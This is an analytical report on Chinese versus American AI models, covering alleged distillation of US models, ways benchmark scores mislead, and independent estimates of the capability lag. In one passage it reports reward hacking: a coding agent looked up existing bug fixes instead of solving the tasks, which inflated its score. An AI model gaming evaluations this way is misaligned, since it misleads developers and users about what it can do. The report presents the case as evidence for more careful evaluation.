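OpenAI has released no models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". If the first is GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, three of the twelve models existed in time for the original R1. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

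Later versions can explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for updates during 2025, including a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 at the end of the year. If the agencies mean all of these versions, the list is plausible, but the stated period is still wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so DeepSeek could hardly have distilled either by the middle of the year.

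Reading the list this way also weakens the argument about cost. The $5.6 million is for the original V3, which DeepSeek had finished eight months before GPT-5 came out, so data from GPT-5 can't be one of its hidden costs.

Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. This fits the presence of GPT-4o on the list and is more relevant to the original models than most of the evidence the agencies cite. Yusuf Mahmood pointed out in testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. But external data can come from many places, and the list leaves out o1, the model that R1 was meant to rival.

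The entry for Moonshot has oddities too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it didn't require evading access limits. It also seems to count one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. These oddities suggest that the agencies assembled the lists loosely, so the lists aren't a reliable guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one. They don't refute the main accusation, for which the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

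### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Claude Fable 5?

The agencies also write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had made the same accusation in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

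Xian counted from 1 July. The blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, gives 37 days between the two releases. The counts probably differ because the US government had taken Fable off the market in June.

Even 37 days is too short for pre-training. Under the earlier assumptions about K3, pre-training on 8,000 chips would have taken about 11 weeks, so Moonshot must have done most or all of it before it could buy access to Fable.

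But a late round of fine-tuning is possible. Collecting a million answers would take about eight hours at the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba. Moonshot could have trained K3 on a dataset the size of R1's in under an hour, using 8,000 chips working at V3's speed. That would have left most of the 37 days for reinforcement learning and testing.

Lambert still thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of post-training, and developers then have to filter more data, run long reinforcement learning and correct the model's behaviour. He also writes that open research projects have had great difficulty updating their training methods to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

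Xian's reply therefore refutes the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but the agencies' narrower claim could still be true. Older Claude models are a more likely source of training data than Fable, because Anthropic had already reported Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February, about five months before K3 came out.

### China's replies and the legal position

China's foreign ministry called the advisory "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington had called the White House's claims "pure slander". A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's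 open models.

In private, however, Chinese officials seem to have defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they did so at talks in Chengdu in July, where they also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper, without telling them to use American models.

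The officials are right that the technique is standard. Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Some also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building whole products on Chinese models.

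OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so a developer that trains on them without permission breaks a contract. It is less clear whether this also breaks the law. Shen reports that several AI experts objected to the accusations against Moonshot, arguing that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that courts have not settled whether model outputs count as trade secrets. It considers charges of unauthorised access a more direct fit, because the developers allegedly used fraudulent accounts.

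A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave Reuters a measurement.

### How much does distillation add?

The gain is difficult for outsiders to measure, as Just Security also acknowledges, because it depends on the skill, the model being trained and how well the developer uses the data. According to ignacyr, people have compared models' answers to the same prompts and found similarities between K3 and Claude. Such tests can support a suspicion that one model learned from another, but they are a poor guide to how much it learned, because a model can copy another's phrasing without becoming much better at mathematics. It may also have picked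 up the phrasing from AI-written text on the web.

Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. A first set of good answers from a stronger model gives the developer's model a starting point, but it still needs much more work to approach K3 or GLM-5.2. He believes distillation's share of the final performance is shrinking because developers now do far more reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

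The technology analyst Ben Thompson disagrees, arguing that Chinese developers now distil during reinforcement learning itself and that this makes distillation more important. Anthropic's report that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers gives his view some support. Lambert replies that models are unreliable graders and that grading with one as expensive as Fable would cost too much.

The number of exchanges supports Lambert's view in DeepSeek's case. Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero, adjusted to fit the GPU-hours that DeepSeek later disclosed, implies that the model wrote roughly 100 million answers during its reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, Claude could have graded only about one answer in 700 in a run of that size. DeepSeek could have used those grades to train its own grader, and Lambert guesses that it did something similar or ran a small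 experiment. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, however, would be enough to grade every answer in such a run.

### What share of the saving can be assigned to it?

Training on American models' outputs directly accounts for almost none of the saving in DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Nearly all of that run's cost was pre-training, and training on a token written by GPT-4o takes as much computation as training on one written by a person. V3 cost less to train than Llama 3.1 405B mainly because it has fewer active parameters, and distillation doesn't change that number.

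Training on American models' outputs could have made V3 better than its training budget would otherwise allow. Suppose that without those outputs DeepSeek would have needed twice the computation to reach the same performance. The final run would then have cost about $11 million, still less than a fifth of the $61.7 million for Llama's run. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's cost advantage over it would fall from a factor of about five to under three. The factor of two is only an illustration, and the true factor could be much smaller.

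Distillation could have saved the most on total development cost, because a developer with a teacher model needs fewer human-written examples and fewer experiments to find out what good training data looks like. The agencies say it significantly reduces time and expense but don't say by how much. Denain and Wu's comparison of research budgets shows no obvious saving on experiments at Z.ai, which the agencies accuse of distilling billions of tokens. But the comparison is rough, and most of Z.ai's alleged distillation came after the period it covers.

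The effect on newer models may be larger than on V3, because developers now spend much more on post-training, where they use most distilled data. A controlled experiment could measure how much the technique helps. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3's base model, so a research group could fine-tune one copy on Claude's answers and another on an open model's answers, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare the results. The group would need Anthropic's permission to train on Claude's answers.

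## How can an accurate benchmark score give a wrong impression?

A developer can report every score correctly and still make its model seem better than it is. It can publish mainly the tests that suit the model, or test it under better conditions than its rivals had. The model may have seen the questions during training, or the developer may have trained it for the kinds of task that popular rankings reward. Recent Chinese releases include examples of all of these. American developers do much of this too, though on limited evidence Chinese models' scores seem to drop somewhat more when the questions are new.

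### Which tests the developer publishes

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The blogger scaling01 (2026) sorted them by type in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*: 12 tested vision, 12 tested agents, which carry out a task in many steps using software tools, eight tested coding, and only three tested knowledge and reasoning. The list included little hard mathematics and no tests of cybersecurity, long texts or how many tokens K3 needs to finish a job. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

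Moonshot's model card, released with the weights later that month, lists 45 tests. The table below shows how many K3 won, using the score with tools where the card gives scores both with and without them. Some totals are below 45 because the card has no score for the American model on some tests.

| Type of test | Wins over Opus 4.8 | Wins over GPT-5.6 Sol | Wins over Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
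| Coding | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agents | 21 of 22 | 16 of 21 | 8 of 20 |
| Vision | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
| All | 43 of 45 | 30 of 44 | 15 of 41 |

K3's share of wins over GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 54 percent at launch to 68 percent on the model card, although Moonshot had not released a new model in between. The biggest change was an increase in agent tests from 12 to 22, and K3 wins about three quarters of those. If all four types of test counted equally, its share would be 60 percent. A win also counts the same however small the margin, and eight of the 30 wins are by less than one point.

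The shortage of mathematics tests probably made K3 look better than it is, since it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, in Epoch AI's first results. But a missing test doesn't always hide a weakness. Moonshot's model card added a test of reasoning over long texts, on which K3 had the highest score of the six models listed. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot also reported nothing for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, but there is a good reason to omit it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends that all developers stop reporting it, because every model OpenAI examined had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

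An outside tester can avoid this kind of selection by choosing its tests before it sees any results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for DeepSeek V4. CAISI (2026) found that the model looked considerably closer to the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen than on the tests CAISI had chosen.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Researchers can look for contamination by measuring how easily the model predicts the text of a test, but this is weak evidence because some text is easy to predict even if the model hasn't seen it. Better methods are to check whether the model can complete a question from its first half, or to compare its scores on old and newly written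 questions.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI compared models' scores on old and new questions. The old test, GSM8K, consists of school word problems that had been online since 2021. For the new test, GSM1k, people wrote 1,205 problems of similar difficulty without help from AI. The largest drop from the old test to the new one was about 8 points, for a model in the Yi family from the Chinese start-up 01.AI. The leading American models of the time lost little or nothing. Even models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so memory explained only part of their scores.

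In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang, Dong and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model completed the question exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a test that appeared after Qwen2.5, it completed no questions exactly. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when they rewarded its answers at random during training. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The gains from random rewards on MATH-500 had therefore probably come from memorized material.

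The newest evidence, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), is more direct. It describes an experiment on four Chinese base models (models before post-training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash even reproduced a misspelling of "example" from the coding test HumanEval. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

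| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, which is convincing evidence that Baidu's training data contained the tests. But ERNIE's true average may be higher than 68.55, because the adjustment also marks leaked questions wrong when the model could have solved them without having seen them.

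The published figures imply that ERNIE scored lower on the questions that it did not reproduce. It got about 97 percent of those right on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, compared with 98.6 percent on the whole test, and about 86 percent on GSM8K, compared with 91.2 percent. ERNIE may be good at these rather easy tests. It may also have memorised more questions than the strict matching rule could detect. Only a new set of matched questions, like GSM1k, could show how much of its score comes from memory.

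Researchers have also found signs of contamination in Kimi K3.1 Pro, this time apparently from post-training. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent completes tasks on a computer, and a program checks the result against rules hidden from the agent. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that K3.1 Pro wrote out such rules, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3 percent of its attempts, while K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

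*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a partial replication. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Across the benchmark, an automatic judge found hidden rules in 14.3 percent of tasks while K3.1 Pro was solving them, and in 51.5 percent when the researchers prompted it for its instructions. The rates for K3 were 1.6 and 9.1 percent.

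This matters because Terminal-Bench was the main evidence for Moonshot's boldest claim about K3.1 Pro. According to Franzen, Artificial Analysis measured scores of 13 percent for K3 and 67 percent for K3.1 Pro. Suppose that K3.1 Pro passed every task in which it mentioned a hidden rule, and would have failed them all without knowing the rules. That knowledge would then have added about 14 points to its score, roughly a quarter of the gain. If the same were true of every task whose rules it could recall when prompted, the knowledge would have added about 51 points, nearly the whole gain. Both assumptions are extreme, since a model that knows a rule might have passed without it. But the range is so wide that the test is poor evidence of how much Moonshot improved the model.

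### Agent software, effort and attempts

An agent's score also depends on the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. For many of the coding scores in Moonshot's K3 table, K3 ran in Moonshot's own program, Kimi Code, while its rivals ran in other programs. This could give K3 an advantage, but the difference is small where Moonshot reports K3's scores with both Kimi Code and another program. K3 scored 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simple independent program. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Kimi Code.

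The choice of program for the rivals had a larger effect. At launch, Moonshot reported scores of 84.6 for Fable 5 and 88.3 for K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to ifeng's *Kimi K3实测* (2026). On the later model card, Moonshot used the best score it could find for each rival across different programs, which raised Fable 5's score to 88.0 and cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

Fable 5 is also at a disadvantage because its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, a switch that Moonshot's footnotes call a fallback. Fallbacks occurred on 35 percent of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding projects, where K3 beat Fable by 42 to 35. The result fairly reflects what a customer would get from Fable, but it is a poor estimate of the gap between the two underlying models, which is what people usually want to know when they ask whether China has caught up.

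Testers also set different limits on how long a model may work. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed 500,000 tokens per task, counted by its own weighting. It says its scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of this limit. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers, can also affect scores. Moonshot ran K3 at the maximum setting throughout, which is fair if its rivals also ran at their maximum. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the same results.

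The number of attempts can change a score even more. On ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, Moonshot reports the share of questions that a model solves at least once in five attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving each question on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected score is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

With p at 10 percent, this gives 41 percent, the same as K3's score with Python. Real questions differ in difficulty, so K3's actual success rate on a single attempt may not be 10 percent. All the scores in that row use the same method, so the ranking of the models may be sound, but 41 percent makes K3 sound more capable than it would seem to someone who asked each question once.

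Agents can also look up the answers. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real software bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the solutions may be on the web or in the project's stored history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding-software company Cursor. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out in 63 percent of the tasks it solved. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lost 21.48 points under similar controls, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026).

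Finally, the program that grades the answers may be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stricter checks written for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These checks rejected 2,184 of 11,041 proposed fixes, about one in five. The top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, the first-placed agent fell to fifth, and every agent in the top 30 changed rank.

### The company that runs the model

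Many companies host the same open-weight model under the same name, but they don't all run it equally well. A host may store the weights with fewer bits per number to save memory, or make a mistake in the software that handles the model's requests to use tools.

This can also make Chinese models look worse than they are. *How far behind are open models* points out that people who run private tests often use outside hosts instead of the developer's own service, to keep their questions secret. If those hosts run the model badly, the tests will exaggerate its weaknesses. CAISI reduced this risk by running DeepSeek V4 on chips it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

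Moonshot addresses this problem with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests that compare a host's version of a Kimi model with Moonshot's own. An early version mainly tested tool use, including whether the hosted model called a tool when Moonshot's did and formatted the request correctly. The tests can expose faulty hosting, but they take a lot of work to run. In the discussion of a post by Alifatisk (2026), one reader objected that a 15-hour test on powerful hardware would be hard to reproduce or run widely. A host could also pass the test and change its settings the next day.

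### Training towards the test

A developer can improve a benchmark score without using any of the test questions, by generating similar tasks, training the model on them and learning what the graders reward. To some extent this is ordinary product development, since a company that wants a good coding agent has to train it on coding tasks. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as a sign of general ability.

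K3.1 Pro's gains fit this pattern. Alongside the 54-point rise on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Franzen reports a 15-point rise on a test of work with business software. The model gained only 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, and 2 points each on tests of physics and scientific programming. In Moonshot's own table, K3.1 Pro is within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but 25 points behind it on Terminal-Bench Science. Scientific tasks may need knowledge that K3.1 Pro lacks, and Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the result. Still, a reader who saw only the first score would expect the two models to be much closer on the science test.

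Making small changes to familiar tasks is a better test of whether a skill transfers. MaxxBench, a newer test, is based on DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 coding tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. Lo and Lo, who designed MaxxBench, changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of the tasks and updated the grading to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which could explain some of the drop. The replication included no American models, so it can't show whether these two are unusual.

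Developers have a reason to concentrate on the skills that rankings weight most heavily. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and thinks the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. A model that improves at those two skills will rise in the ranking even if it gets no better at mathematics.

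Preference leaderboards can also reward a model's style. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings. Visitors can't check every fact, so a friendly tone or neat formatting can win votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average have been about 20 points too high by chance. The researchers also trained a model on data from the site, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

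The best-known case is Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on the Arena. The score was real, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wasn't available to the public. When the downloadable version was later added to the Arena, it ranked about 32nd.

### Is this particular to Chinese developers?

These cases show that American developers have misleading scores too. Contamination isn't new in American models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites an analysis which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath problems that other developers couldn't see.

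It is harder to say whether Chinese models are affected more than Western ones. One simple comparison uses AIME, an American school mathematics competition that sets new questions every year. Most models do worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which had been online for longer. In Artificial Analysis's results, seven Chinese models lost an average of 21 percent of their score and 12 Western models lost 10 percent. But in results from another testing firm, Vals AI, the losses were almost the same, at 11.2 and 10.8 percent. With samples this small, the result depends heavily on which models are included, and all these models are now old.

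A broader comparison in *How far behind are open models* points the same way. Across 17 benchmarks, open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail closed ones by nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Contamination and training towards public tests could explain this difference, but so could poor hosting or the advantages that American developers had on some of the private tests. K3 is an exception. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with entirely private questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

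Researchers also find contamination more easily in models they can download. The November study could test base models from four Chinese companies because the companies had published them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models behind their leading products, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. Among the four Chinese companies, DeepSeek's and Tencent's averages each fell by less than 2 points while Baidu's fell by almost 17, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how far to trust its scores.

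### How to judge a new score table

A reader can check most of these problems in a few minutes when a developer publishes a new table:

1. List the skills that the table leaves out, and look for tests that the developer reported for its last model but has now dropped.
2. Find out who produced each score. Give little weight to tests that the developer designed itself, such as Moonshot's Kimi Code Bench.
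3. Read the footnotes for differences in agent software, effort, attempts and fallbacks. Where these differ between models, treat a lead of a point or two as a tie.
4. Look for results on private questions, or on questions newer than the model. If the model ranks much lower there, trust those results more, after checking who hosted it.
5. Compare the gains over the developer's previous model. A huge rise on one famous test and small rises on related ones suggest training for that test, or contamination.
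6. Compare scores only within one version of a ranking. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but 44 in October, after the firm had revised the index. K3.1 Pro's 55 in October was therefore a gain of 11 points, although it looks like a loss next to the July figure.

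## How far behind American models are they on independent tests?

On independent tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 are about one to eight months behind the best American ones, with most estimates between two and eight. The estimates vary mainly because testers use different tests. Chinese models match or nearly match American ones in competition mathematics and web page design, but are much further behind in hacking, research-level mathematics and unpublished programming tasks.

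These figures are capability lags, meaning how many months earlier the best American models reached the level a Chinese model has now. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some journalists thought the lag had almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the release with earlier estimates of six to 12 months, which had reassured American policymakers. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who said K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks".

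### How testers merge many tests into one score

A plain average of benchmark scores works only if every model has taken every test. It also treats a rise from 95 to 97 percent on an easy test like a rise from 15 to 17 percent on a hard one. Item response theory, a method from school and aptitude testing, avoids both problems. It treats each model as a student and assumes that the chance of success depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty:

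chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. The chance rises to 73 percent if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88 percent if it is two units higher. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best predict all the recorded answers. The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models have taken both tests.

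The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the predictions.

CAISI applies this formula to single questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), applies a similar one to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

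The results are uncertain. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI has since changed its statistical model to estimate the uncertainty better. In scores from spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range covers about nine months of progress, since the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other recent models have similarly lopsided ranges, which suggests that they share much of the error, so the gaps between models are probably more certain than the scores.

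### How a score gap becomes a lag in months

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, and its lag depends on how one counts:

- The first American model with a higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 points. It came out five months before K2.6.
- GPT-5, with 150 points, was slightly weaker than K2.6 and came out eight and a half months before it.
- A straight line between those two models reaches 151.6 points just under seven months before K2.6.
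- The best American model on the list at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead. At 14 points a year, that is just over five months.

A tester can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. CAISI does this, and scaling01 prefers this method because it uses more of the data and treats both countries alike. But a trend line can hide a sudden change, such as the release of one unusually good model.

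All these methods look back to find when the best American models were at the Chinese model's current level. Another approach is to look forward and estimate when Chinese models will match today's best American models. The two approaches give the same lag only if both countries advance at the same speed. Using the ECI trend lines, scaling01 found that K3 was about six months behind when looking back. The forward estimate was that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview's estimated 161 points in March 2027, with a range from late December 2026 to June 2027. That is 11 months after April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. Looking back is more reliable because it doesn't require a forecast.

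### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed official comparison is CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, all chosen in advance. Two were held-out tests, with unpublished questions. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a non-public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs.

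| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
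| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | All | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it in hacking and on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest.

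The overall rating comes from the same theory. Every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a given task by three, so the 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiply them by:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

The rating gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12 times V4's. If V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. If V4 has a 10 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has a 58 percent chance. But if V4 has a 97 percent chance, GPT-5.5 can improve on it by less than 3 percentage points. The large rating gap is therefore consistent with the near parity in mathematics, where all four models scored at least 90 percent and a stronger model had little room to score higher.

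The factor of 12 describes an average kind of task. Applied to V4's 44 percent on PortBench, it would give GPT-5.5 about 91 percent, well above its actual 78. The difference arises partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and partly because models are better at some kinds of work than others, which a single number for ability can't capture.

CAISI concluded that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own table, which like most such tables favours its maker, V4 is level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. The estimated lag therefore differs by six months depending on whose tests are used. The uncertainty from the margin of error in V4's rating, 28 points, is much smaller. It equals about two weeks of progress if American models rose from about 800 to 1260 points in the eight and a half months between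 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The rating also depends on how the fields are weighted. All five count equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 is weak, make up two fifths of it. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within a point of it on another, yet its rating is 199 points lower. Someone who needs a model only for science and mathematics could reasonably consider V4 equal to Opus 4.6, and so less than three months behind.

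### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Outsiders can't inspect the questions in PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented an earlier CAISI report as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI might therefore choose tests on which Chinese models do badly.

Committing to the tests in advance stopped CAISI from dropping results it didn't like, but CAISI could still have guessed which fields would favour the American models. The 2025 report had already found that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software and hacking.

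The results are a better defence. ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent foundation, and V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points on it, almost the same as the 34-point gap on PortBench. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so it was probably running the model properly. CAISI published findings that favour V4 too, including its mathematics scores and its lower costs than a comparable American model on most tests.

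One remaining weakness is that developers of closed models could in principle have collected the private questions, because an outsider normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test such a model. DeepSeek never saw them, because CAISI ran V4 on chips it controlled. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on these questions, but the foundation calls its puzzles "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

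### The same pattern in 2025

The report that Lutnick presented compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, and in software and hacking it solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on V3.1.

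| Test | Field | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 50.5 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 56.2 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.3 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 91.8 |

K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test and nearly matched it in general knowledge. It trailed Opus 4, a model more than five months old, in hacking and software. It also scored lower on Cybench than gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that got 49.5 percent. Half a year later, V4 had much the same strengths and weaknesses. CAISI ran both evaluations with similar kinds of test, so their agreement is stronger evidence of Chinese models' uneven abilities than of the exact size of the lag.

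### British and joint tests of hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, has less reason to flatter American companies. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to 10 months for models from January to September 2025.

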